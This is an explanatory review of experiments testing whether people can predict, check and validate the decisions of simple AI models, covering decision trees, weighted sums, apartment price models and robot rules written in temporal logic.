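# Why people struggle to understand even simple AI decisions, and what follows for explainable AI

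## What does it mean to understand an AI's decision, and how is that tested?

Explainable AI is the field that studies how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of the attention goes to large systems whose inner workings nobody can follow in full. But since 2018 researchers have repeatedly found that people can fail to work out what an AI system will decide even when the whole system fits on a page they can read. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) led people through a short formula line by line, with a blank to fill in for each intermediate result. Of the 930 participants who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried, 338 arrived at the wrong decision. Whether they failed to understand the formula or only made a mistake in using it depends on how one defines understanding.

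### Models, and explanations added to them

A model is a rule that turns facts about a case into an output, such as a price or a yes-or-no decision. A computer usually derives the rule from past cases. The facts are called the model's features, such as income and payment history for a loan, or floor area and number of bathrooms for an apartment.

A weighted sum is one of the simplest models. It multiplies each feature by a fixed number, the feature's weight, and adds up the results. If the output has to be yes or no, the model compares the total with a cutoff. A decision tree is a flow chart in which each step compares one feature with a threshold, and the result determines the next step, until a branch ends in a decision. A neural network stacks weighted sums in layers. Each layer computes several sums, applies a simple function to each total (such as replacing negative numbers with zero),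 and passes the results to the next layer as features. The network that Slack and colleagues used had three such sums in its middle layer. The networks behind today's chatbots have billions of weights.

A simple model is one whose whole rule can be shown to a person, such as a short weighted sum, a small tree or a few written rules. Size matters more than type, because a weighted sum with very many features, or a very deep tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network (Lipton, 2016, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*). Lipton's strict standard, called simulatability, was whether a person could take the input and the model's weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Machine learning researchers still use this standard. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its decision trees to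 keep them simulatable. In experiments, simulatability has come to mean something slightly looser, which is how well a person can predict the model's output by any method.

People can read some models directly, while others come with an explanation, which is information given with an output to show how or why the system produced it. The explanation might be a list of the most important features, a highlighted patch of an image or a similar past case. A weighted sum can be the model itself or an explanation of another model. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained a small neural network to sort wines and mushrooms into two types, then explained it with two approximations, a weighted sum and a decision tree. Where an approximation disagrees with the network, someone who reasons flawlessly from it will predict the network's output wrongly. People's mistakes with a simple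 model shown in full are especially informative because they can't come from a mismatch between the explanation and the model.

### From impressions to tests

For years, researchers mostly assumed without testing that certain kinds of model were understandable. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed measuring interpretability by having people carry out tasks. The most direct way is to watch real users do their work with the system's help, such as doctors making diagnoses. A cheaper way is to give lay people a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, and most of the experiments on simple models use this method. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allowed for evaluation without people, using a formal proxy such as a model's sparsity, but chiefly where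 human experiments had already shown that the proxy tracks understanding.

Few researchers have taken up the proposal. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, of which 128 (0.7%) reported some form of human study.

An invented example shows what the main tests involve. Suppose a bank decides on loans with this weighted sum:

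Score = 2 × (income in tens of thousands) − 3 × (missed payments)

The bank approves the loan if the score is 4 or more. Ana earns 50,000 and has missed two payments, so her score is 10 − 6 = 4, and the bank approves her loan.

In **forward simulation**, a person predicts the model's output for a new case. Ben earns 30,000 and has missed one payment. His score is 6 − 3 = 3, so the right answer is "refused". Whether Ben would have repaid the money does not matter, because the task is to predict the model's output.

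In **counterfactual simulation**, a person sees one case with its output, then predicts the output after the case has changed. For example, Ana got her loan with two missed payments, and the person predicts what would happen with three. Her score would be 10 − 9 = 1, and the bank would refuse her. Slack and colleagues tested the same skill with what they called "what if" questions.

Doshi-Velez and Kim originally described this test the other way round, with the person saying what would have to change to get a different output. For Ben, an income of 35,000 would do it, and so would a clean payment record. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked for predictions instead because that was easier to run on a large scale. Rawshan and colleagues kept the older form, asking participants to pick one feature and move a slider as little as they could to flip the output. Finding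 a change means working backwards from the result, which is a different task from predicting it, so a score on one version can't be used to estimate the score on the other.

**Error detection** means noticing that the model's output is wrong and correcting for it. Carl earns 200,000 and has missed eleven payments. His score is 40 − 33 = 7, which is comfortably enough for approval. Anyone who works out the 7 has simulated the model correctly, but a careful reader should still question the loan because of the missed payments. Nothing in the formula shows that the approval may be wrong, so the reader has to rely on what they know about lending.

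Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the two skills separately in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants saw New York apartments and a model that predicted their prices. For each apartment, they guessed the model's prediction (*u*), saw the actual prediction (*m*), and then gave their own estimate of the price (*p*). The difference |*m* − *u*| measures how badly a participant simulated the model, and |*m* − *p*| measures how far the participant departed from it. On ordinary apartments a small departure was sensible, because the model was more accurate than the participants. But the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. A large departure on that apartment was a sign that the participant had noticed the model's mistake.

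**Validation.** A person judges whether every behaviour a system's rules allow is one its user would accept. The reader has only the rules, and must think of a case like Carl's or satisfy themselves that none could exist, whereas in error detection they are given Carl's file. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with a game of capture the flag. Participants read a set of rules for a team of robots and judged whether the team was bound to win. A rule set was valid only if every plan that obeyed it won, so one losing plan made it invalid, however many others won. This is harder than checking one given plan against the rules, as earlier experiments on such rules had asked people to do.

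People can pass one of these tests and fail another. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, treat forward simulation as a minimal requirement for understanding, which also involves other abilities. Some of their participants predicted an AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked which one it used. Their mental model, or working idea of how the system behaves, was wrong but good enough for the cases they saw. A review for the US defence research agency DARPA by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, had already recommended combining prediction tasks with interviews.

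Asking people whether they feel they understand may not be a good substitute for testing them, though it would be much easier. Hase and Bansal had participants rate explanations from 1 to 7 and found no evidence that the ratings predicted who would answer correctly.

### What "single-shot" covers

Most of these experiments use a single-shot setting, in which a person judges one decision at a time from what is on the screen and cannot question the system or watch it work over weeks. The study by Slack and colleagues fits this description most closely. Participants ran a model on one case, answered one question about a slightly changed case, and then moved on to a different model.

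Many researchers give participants a short training phase before the test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants price ten apartments and learn each one's actual sale price before pricing the twelve that counted. Hase and Bansal's forward test began with 16 worked examples, which participants could not look back at later, and some complained that they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Baer and colleagues gave participants 20 practice rounds and showed them the right answer after each. Failure after such practice is somewhat stronger evidence of a real difficulty than failure on first sight, but the practice still provides far less experience than a loan officer gains from using the same system for a year.

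*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) went beyond the single-shot setting. Participants tried to predict whether a model would label a hotel review genuine or fake, and during the study they could rewrite reviews and watch the model's output change as they typed. On average, they saw its response to 225 different texts. One of the models was a weighted sum with a weight for each word in its vocabulary, too many to print on a page. People predicted this model's label correctly 53.1% of the time without explanations and 54.5% of the time when the training rounds had shown them the weights.

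### What guessing would score

An accuracy figure is informative only when compared with its guessing baseline, the score a person could reach without understanding anything. For those two percentages, the baseline was about 50%. Baer and colleagues report a mean of 69% for participants whose explanations were entirely correct, on a task where chance was also 50%. That is less than two-fifths of the way from guessing to a perfect score, though a perfect score may have been out of reach because some of the cases were ambiguous. The mean was also not a typical score, since some people did very well and others stayed near chance.

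Besides guessing blindly, a person can score points without understanding the model by ignoring it and giving the true answer. One of Hase and Bansal's models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and was right about 81% of the time. On an ordinary sample of reviews, anybody who could tell praise from complaint would therefore have matched the model's answer about 81% of the time. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal picked cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. In counterfactual tests, a person can answer "no change" every time without effort, so Hase and Bansal, like Slack and colleagues, arranged for the output to change half of the time.

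The robot study by Siu and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Participants chose among three answers: valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy the rules, and invalid because some permitted plan would lose. Picking at random would score about 33%, but half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50%. Participants averaged 45%, which is above the first baseline but below the second.

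When the output is a price, researchers can't compute a chance level, so they need a comparison group. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 252 people price the apartments without a model, which showed how much the model had improved or worsened the other participants' estimates.

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers also need a baseline for how well people predict the model without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a 2026 paper on language models, divides the test into two phases. The predictor first sees a question, the model's answer to it and a changed question, and predicts the model's new answer. The predictor then sees the explanation and predicts again. The difference in accuracy is the explanation's effect. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison with human participants and with language models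 standing in for them. The difference can be negative if the explanation misleads the predictor. It can also be close to zero because the first predictions were already accurate, which leaves even an excellent explanation little room to improve them.

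## Can people work out what a simple model will decide, and see when it is wrong?

In 2019, Slack and colleagues had 1,000 people each run three small models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the features into a number between 0 and 1, and its output is "yes" if that number is above 0.5. The features had names like *a* and *b* and stood for nothing, so participants could not use what they knew about loans or apartments.

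For the regression, participants filled in a worksheet line by line and could paste the last calculation into Google's search bar. For the network, they filled in the same kind of worksheet, with a page for each layer. After each model, they got a changed case, where they could see their earlier working but had no blanks to fill in.

The table shows how many of the 930 people in the analysis answered correctly.

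| Model | Original case | Changed case | Both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Slack and colleagues read these numbers as support for a common belief among machine learning researchers that people can interpret trees and regressions but not neural networks. Their criterion was whether participants did better than chance on both questions. The tree and the regression passed. The network passed on the original case but failed on the changed one, where 499 right answers out of 930 could be luck.

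This is a low bar, because with 930 people, any score above about 55% would have passed, even after the researchers corrected for running many tests at once. We can roughly allow for guessing by assuming that everyone either worked out the answer or guessed at random. On the regression, 338 people were wrong, so about 338 others would have been right by luck, which leaves about 254 people (27%) who worked it out. The same calculation gives 54% for the tree and 20% for the network. In reality, people don't divide so neatly into these two groups, since someone can make an arithmetic mistake and still end up on the right side of the cutoff.

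Slack and colleagues gave the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's computer-generated risk score and argue about how it would change if the facts were slightly different. A lawyer who got both answers right only 46% of the time would need help. The researchers called their tasks a minimum requirement because a model that people can't work through should not count as interpretable, but people may still struggle in other ways with one they can. The results are better evidence for the ranking of the models than for calling any of them "interpretable". People did clearly better with the tree than with the regression or the network. They did better with the regression than with the network only on the changed case and on getting both cases right.

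### Counting the steps

Slack and colleagues also wanted to predict how hard a model would be for people without testing it on them. They counted the operations a computer performs to run the model on one case. In a tree, each branch point takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the branch has ended, and making the comparison. Reaching the answer takes two more. One case in their example tree passed through five branch points, so it needed 17 operations. Another passed through ten and needed 32.

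Difficulty therefore depends on the case as well as the model. One person's decision could take twice as much work to follow as another's, even if both came from the same tree. In the regressions and networks, however, every case took the same number of steps.

People are likely to make more mistakes on longer calculations because each step is another chance to get something wrong. If a person gets each step right with probability *q*, the chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is *q*ⁿ. Someone who is 99% reliable on each step would complete 17 steps without a mistake 84% of the time, 32 steps 72% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time.

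The results only partly fit this explanation. Accuracy on the trees fell as the number of operations rose. There was no clear trend on the regressions or the networks, though the operation counts for each covered a narrower range. Every network took more operations than any regression, yet people ran the networks on the original case almost as accurately (556 correct answers, against 592 for the regressions). If slips were the main problem, the gap should be much wider. Slack and colleagues suspected that some participants had not understood the worksheets at all, and those people would do badly however short the calculation was.

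For all three models, people took longer as the number of operations increased, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, so the researchers suggested that people struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. The study had no trees or regressions of that size, so the failures could be due to the length of the calculation or to neural networks themselves.

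### When complexity costs time instead of accuracy

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. They invented aliens with particular tastes so that nobody could answer from experience. One rule might be that a grumpy alien on a rainy day wants dairy or vegetables. Three of the six experiments were about food, and the other three had the same structure but used symptoms and drugs.

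Participants did three tasks: choosing a food that satisfied the rules, checking a suggested meal against the rules, and deciding whether the verdict on a meal would change if one fact about the situation changed. The researchers varied the rules by making the lists longer, repeating conditions in more of the lines, or adding new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recurred.

More complex rules took longer to use. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra concept added about six. Repeating conditions made no significant difference. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out each concept every time it was used than when each concept had its own name and definition, as a programmer might arrange it. The researchers had expected the opposite. Spelling concepts out might have been faster because people could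 settle the question in one long line instead of looking in two places.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, which seems to conflict with what Slack and colleagues found for trees. The difference may come from who took part and what they were told to prioritize. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. They also excluded anyone who failed both sets of three practice questions, along with six people who took over five minutes on a single question. Only 367 of the 900 people they recruited remained, whereas Slack's team kept 93% of its participants. People who have shown they can do a task, and who are willing to take their time, can handle a harder version by slowing down. When Lage's team set time limits in pilot studies, accuracy dropped sharply.

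The exclusions also limit how far the study's results apply to people in general. Around 59% of recruits were excluded from the analysis, nearly all because of their scores on the practice questions. Lage's team thought many of them were rushing to collect their payment, but some may have tried and failed, and the practice scores can't distinguish the two groups.

In all six of Lage's experiments, even the people who remained were less accurate at judging the effect of a changed fact than at choosing a food or drug. Their odds of a right answer were between 31% and 82% lower. In Slack's study, the changed case was no harder than the original for trees. One likely reason is that Slack's participants had already worked through the original case and only had to follow the tree once more, while Lage's had to work out two answers and compare them.

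### Reading a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man

A more recent experiment used a model that plays a video game. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted decision trees to copy the moves of neural networks that had learned to play by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Fifty people looked at situations from Ms. Pac-Man alongside a tree and worked out which of nine moves the tree would choose. Each person answered four questions.

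Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves "human comprehensibility". However, the paper charts people's answers without giving an accuracy rate, so the results can't be compared directly with Slack's 77% for trees. It also has no comparison group and gives no baseline for guessing.

The questions also don't match the tree printed in the paper. They list values for Features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the printed tree starts with Feature 13 and a threshold of 0.81, and the worked example goes on to Features 7 and 11. The questions do fit a tree from a precursor to the study, Qian and Zhao (2025), *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. That earlier study had 30 participants, all with some training in reinforcement learning. The 50 people in the later study may have been reading the older tree.

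The older tree is easy to follow. In the second question, Feature 12 is 6,893, Feature 4 is 765 and Feature 2 is 6,188. The tree checks whether Feature 12 is at most 14,173, then Feature 4 at most 2,305, then Feature 2 at most 6,695. All three are, so it chooses move 7. By Slack's count, this takes 11 operations, fewer than either route in Slack's example.

But a person could do this perfectly and learn nothing about how to play Ms. Pac-Man. The features are numbers that a neural network computed from the screen image, and nobody knows what they represent. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. Someone who reaches "move 7" can't tell from the tree whether the move is good or bad.

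The tree also only approximates the network, like the ones that Rawshan and colleagues used, and the right answer was whatever the tree chose. The trees printed in the 2026 paper stop after three levels to keep them readable, but the researchers measured game scores using the full trees.

### Predicting apartment prices

Most people have some idea of what a home should cost, so participants in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had a chance of noticing a wrong answer. The four experiments had 3,800 participants in total, none of whom took part twice.

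Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The researchers varied whether the model used all eight facts or only two (bathrooms and floor area), and whether its formula was visible or hidden. Each participant saw one of the four resulting versions.

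The four versions gave the same prediction for all but one of the test apartments. To do this, the researchers gave both formulas the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, chose apartments on which the formulas agreed, and rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in how people behaved therefore had to come from how the model looked on the screen.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Perhaps people shown eight weights try to do the sum and lose track, while people shown no formula name a plausible price.

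Predicting the model's output more accurately did not help people use it better. For ordinary apartments, participants would have done best to copy the model. Yet people who could see the two-feature formula strayed from its predictions about as much as people with the hidden eight-feature one. This was despite the two-feature group reporting slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

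### The apartment with three bathrooms

The overpriced one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula adds $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom, so the floor space contributes $726,000 and the bathrooms contribute $1,050,000. The two extra bathrooms raise the price by $700,000.

A weight like this causes little trouble for most homes, because homes with more bathrooms usually have more bedrooms and are more expensive. Neither formula included the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so both treated the odd apartment as luxurious.

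Participants in all four groups priced this apartment higher than people who had no model. Those who could see the formula, including the weight that caused the mistake, did worse than those who couldn't, because they stayed closer to the model's inflated figure.

This apartment was invented, so it had no true price. The test also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, where the effect was less consistent. People who saw a formula did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction, but their estimates were further from the actual sale price. Having any model made people less accurate on the real apartment, though it had helped them on the ordinary ones.

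Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wondered whether New York's extreme prices had confused people. They repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical American ones. The main results were the same, but the small difference in confidence was no longer significant.

### Two attempts to remove the effect

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the price of all twelve apartments before they heard anything about a model. Then they saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure of how far people move towards a suggestion:

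Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

For example, someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved two-fifths of the way, which is a weight of 0.4. People gave no more weight to the visible two-feature model than to the hidden eight-feature one. Labeling the hidden model "Human Expert" instead of "Model" made no difference either. But this time, people who saw a formula were as good as everyone else at correcting the mistakes on the odd apartments.

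The researchers collected all the first estimates in advance because of a problem in a pilot study. Participants in the pilot had estimated each apartment's price, seen the model's prediction for it, and then moved on to the next. Those who could see the two-feature formula began to give first estimates close to the model's prediction before they had seen it. They had apparently learned the model's price per bathroom and started using it themselves, so their estimates were no longer an independent check on the model.

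Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why people who saw a formula had done worse before. The first was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who saw the two-feature formula had guessed the model's inflated prediction fairly accurately, so the number on their screen was high. Those who saw no formula had assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and had guessed too low. The second was information overload, since people busy with the formula might not notice that the apartment was strange.

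The fourth experiment tested these ideas on 800 people, using only the two-feature model. Participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. Half of them saw a message in red about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the formula corrected the model less than people who didn't, as before. With the message, both groups corrected it more, and the difference between them was no longer significant. The same happened with an even stranger apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

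The effect survived without the guessing step, so anchoring on one's own guess can't fully explain it. Overload fits better, but the evidence for it is indirect. The formula in this experiment had only two weights. If the amount of information were the problem, people who saw eight weights should have been the worst at spotting mistakes, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on that. Distraction may be a more accurate term, since even a short formula gives people something to look at other than the apartment. People might also trust a prediction more once they can see where it came from. The red message would help in either case, because it told people exactly what to look at.

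The third experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it changed several things at once. Participants gave their own estimates first, but they also practised without the model, on three apartments instead of ten.

A visible formula did help the researchers find the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much it added for a bathroom, which they say would have been much harder with a hidden model. They were looking for a weakness in the whole model, whereas the participants were each trying to price one apartment. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, and estate agents might have been quicker to object to the third bathroom.

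### Understanding, or arithmetic and patience?

A test like Slack's may not measure understanding at all. Participants had to multiply negative numbers by decimals and keep track of several totals. They were paid a flat $3.50 however long they took, so even someone good at math might rush and fail. A careful person with a calculator might also pass without any idea of what the model was doing.

The regression worksheet shows how different the two things are. Its final formula gives a result above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so someone who understood this could skip the last step and check whether the total was positive. The changed case has a similar shortcut. In the sample worksheet, feature *a* has a weight of 0.2, so raising *a* by 10 raises the total by 2, and the answer changes only if that moves the total across zero. Feature *d* has a weight of 0, so changing it never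 affects the answer.

Of the 592 people who got the original case right, 425 (72%) also got the changed one right. Among the 338 who got the original wrong, 46% got the changed case right, about what guessing would produce. Some of the 592 had only been lucky the first time, but 72% is still low for a question that requires one small adjustment to a finished calculation. If people understood the regression and merely found the first calculation laborious, the changed case should have been easy for anyone who had got the original right.

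Participants spent much less time on the changed case, which Slack and colleagues took as a sign that people were reasoning about the change instead of redoing the whole calculation. That may be true of the tree, where accuracy held up. For the network, where people scored 54%, it seems more likely that many gave up and guessed.

The apartment experiments are less open to this objection. The model's prediction was already on the screen when participants gave their final estimate, so they had nothing to calculate. They only had to notice that three bathrooms is a strange number for a one-bedroom apartment. Difficulty with arithmetic therefore can't explain why they corrected the model too little. Inattention can explain it, and the effect of the red message suggests that it played a part.

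People can also score well without understanding the rule. In one of the recent studies that extend these experiments, Baer and colleagues also asked people about the rule itself. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 of 20 test cases correctly, only 12 could state the rule the AI was using. Nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern, so a good score was only weak evidence that someone knew the rule. Knowing the rule was a much better sign of a good score, since 12 of the 14 people who stated it correctly had also predicted at least 16 cases correctly.

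## Can people check whether a robot's written rules are safe?

The models in the last section produce one output for each case. A robot's rules often state only what the robot must and must not do, and software picks any route that obeys them. Someone who validates the rules has to decide whether every route they permit would be acceptable.

Engineers often write a robot's rules as a formal specification, a set of statements exact enough for a computer to check whether a route obeys them. Software can also learn these specifications from examples of a robot's behaviour. Many researchers have promoted them as a readable alternative to neural networks.

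### Rules about time

Signal temporal logic is a language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position. Each rule starts from a condition that is true or false at any given moment, such as "the robot is on the flag". An operator then fixes when the condition has to be true:

- G ("globally") means always. G₀₋₂₀ *x* requires *x* to be true at every step from 0 to 20.
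- F ("finally") means at some point. F₀₋₃₀ *x* requires *x* to be true at one or more of the steps from 0 to 30.

Operators can also go inside one another. G₀₋₂₀ F₀₋₅ *x* means that at every step from 0 to 20, *x* must become true within the next five steps.

Here is an invented example. A robot on a grid can move one square per step or stand still. A flag lies six squares to the east. A guard stands right beside the third square of the direct route, never moves, and catches the robot if it comes within one square. A detour around the guard takes eight steps. The robot wins if it reaches the flag by step 30 without getting caught, and it has these rules:

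G₀₋₂₀ (not within one square of the guard) **and** F₀₋₃₀ (on the flag)

In English, the rules require the robot to stay away from the guard between steps 0 and 20 and to reach the flag by step 30. They look safe but aren't, because the ban on approaching the guard ends at step 20. A robot that takes the detour immediately reaches the flag at step 8 and wins. But a robot can also obey both rules by standing still until step 21 and then taking the direct route. That route would reach the flag at step 27, but it passes beside the guard at step 24, and the guard catches the robot on the way.

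Extending the ban to step 30 would make the rules valid. Moving the deadline for the flag to step 5 would make them useless, because no plan could cover six squares in five steps.

### Why validation is harder than prediction

A person can predict a model's output by following one case to one answer, but to validate a set of rules they must be sure that no route the rules allow leads to failure.

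Nobody can check the routes one by one. A robot that can move in four directions or stand still has 5³⁰ possible sequences of 30 moves, or about a billion trillion. Many of these would leave the grid or break a rule, but far too many remain to check. People have to think about kinds of routes instead, and whoever wrote the rules may never have thought of the dangerous kind. Standing still for 21 steps is easy to overlook because it is an odd thing for a robot to do.

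If someone has defined losing exactly, as in a game, a computer can often search for a route that loses. But people may struggle to write down everything they want from a real robot. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of wanting a robot to "watch out for nearby cyclists". A person has to judge whether the rules achieve a goal this vague.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

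The study by Siu and colleagues had 62 participants, most of them members of the public. Each participant judged 30 pairs of a map and a rule set, drawn at random from 60 pairs. The blue team won by bringing a flag home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants first did practice questions with feedback, then earned 67 cents for each right answer in the test.

Participants saw the rules in one of three formats: the raw formula, an English version with each condition on its own line, or a tree with the conditions as branch points. They could answer that the rules were valid, were impossible to obey, or allowed a loss.

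On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, which is less than the 50% or so they would have scored by approving everything. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

Most of the participants' mistakes were approvals of unsafe rules. Participants were right much more often than wrong when the rules were valid, but the reverse was true when the rules permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, and suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In the guard example, a person who did this would approve the rules after thinking of the detour. This shortcut gives the right answer whenever the rules are valid, but the wrong one whenever they permit both wins and losses.

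A general reluctance to say "no" would produce the same pattern. Psychologists have found that people take longer to process negative statements than positive ones and tend to favour leaving things as they are. The experiment can't separate these explanations, though they call for different remedies. Someone who stops searching too early might benefit from a prompt to look for a losing plan, but the prompt may not be enough for someone who is reluctant to reject anything.

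Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. They were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A manager therefore couldn't find the bad approvals by asking people which answers they were unsure about.

### Expertise, plain English and shorter rules

Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the field that develops and uses such specifications. Siu and colleagues had lowered some people's self-ratings after reading their comments, because a few thought everyday arithmetic counted as formal logic. More familiar participants tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28, so familiarity accounted for about 8% of the variation in participants' ranks. The familiar group was also very confident, and its confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong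 answers.

This may be because experts rarely validate rules by hand. They often work on software that learns or checks rules, so they have more practice building rules than finding ways around them. Thirteen people are also too few to tell us much about experts in general.

Participants preferred the English version to the formula and the tree, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Replacing "G₀₋₂₀" with "always, between steps 0 and 20" makes a rule easier to read, but the reader still has to work out what could happen at step 21.

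More complex rules did not significantly reduce accuracy either, although there was a slight trend in that direction. The rule sets had 17 to 49 symbols, fewer than most real robots would need. Accuracy was also so low overall that harder rules had little room to reduce it. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, by contrast, people coped with longer rules by taking more time.

These results contradict the common claim that people can understand formal specifications. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited some social science in support, but none had tested it on anyone other than the authors.

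Some newer work involves people but asks for their opinions instead of testing them. *SpecSyn* (2026), which uses a language model to write formal specifications for computer programs, had 17 graduate students rate how well the specifications helped them understand the programs. The ratings were good but, like the ratings of explanations in Hase and Bansal's study, they are weak evidence that the students could have found a mistake.

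### Asking people to show their work

Hurley and colleagues, including Siu, tried to improve people's performance with active learning, in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. In their game, which was like the guard example, a single robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of any stationary red player. Participants judged ten rule sets as valid or invalid.

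The control group only judged whether the rules were valid. The other two groups also had to draw routes on the map to support each answer. They needed three winning routes that obeyed the rules to call them valid, or one losing route that obeyed the rules to call them invalid. In one of these two groups, software checked each route and rejected any that broke the rules.

| Group | People analysed | Average accuracy | Average time |
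|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments only | 13 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 15 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 15 | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Drawing routes took people nearly twice as long for little or no benefit. Of the 55 people who completed the study, the analysis left out four who had been thinking aloud and eight who appeared to have given up, for example by spending less than a minute per question in the control group.

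The study had so few participants that it could only have detected a large improvement. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of drawing routes with feedback runs from 6 percentage points worse than the control group to 16 points better. The results therefore don't rule out an improvement of 10 points, which would be worth having.

In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the rules. Yet when a rule set was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules than people who correctly rejected it. Those who approved it could follow the rules, but only thought of routes on which the robot won. Some of those who rejected it did so because they had drawn a losing route that the rules did not permit, so the accuracy figures may overstate how well people understood the rules.

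The task may have contributed to this, since anyone inclined to approve had to spend their time drawing winning routes. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing may have focused people on too few of the possibilities. One participant described a more promising approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." After ruling that out, this person checked whether the robot could run out of time. Looking for the worst permitted route is the right method, because one bad route is enough to show that the rules are unsafe.

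### Did people get better between the two studies?

Average accuracy rose from 45% in the first study to 65% in the second, but this doesn't show that active learning worked, because the control group drew no routes and still scored 62%.

Much of the rise may come from having fewer possible answers. Random guessing would score 33% with three answers and 50% with two. Participants in the first study covered about 18% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, and those in the second covered 30%.

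The second study's game also had one robot instead of a team, and the robot didn't have to carry anything home. This time, participants learned the game from videos and an interactive tutorial, but their rule sets were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols. The second study also left out people who gave up, which probably raised the average.

The bias towards approval did not clearly reappear in the second study, which found no significant difference in how accurately people judged valid and invalid rule sets. That study had fewer participants, and each answered a third as many questions, so it could have missed a moderate bias. Still, the evidence for the bias in validation comes mainly from the first study.

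### Following one route is easier

Trained students have done much better on tests of reading formal specifications, but those tests were easier. Most used linear temporal logic, which has the same "always" and "finally" operators but no step numbers.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested students after lectures on the subject. The students were wrong 2% to 3% of the time when judging whether a given sequence of events obeyed a formula, 16% when describing a formula in English, and 21% to 25% when writing one. Another group of students, who had a textbook but no lecture, were wrong 27% of the time when judging sequences and 48% when describing formulas.

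Researchers at a symposium on this kind of logic made more mistakes than the trained students, with an 8% error rate on single sequences. The researchers had no refresher and many were short of time, whereas the students had just studied the material.

Some mistakes come from misunderstanding the operators. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that students and researchers often added an "always" that was not in the formula, or left out one that was needed. For example, some read a rule that applies only if a light is on now as applying whenever the light is on. Someone who makes this mistake while checking a robot's rules will believe that a restriction lasts longer than it does.

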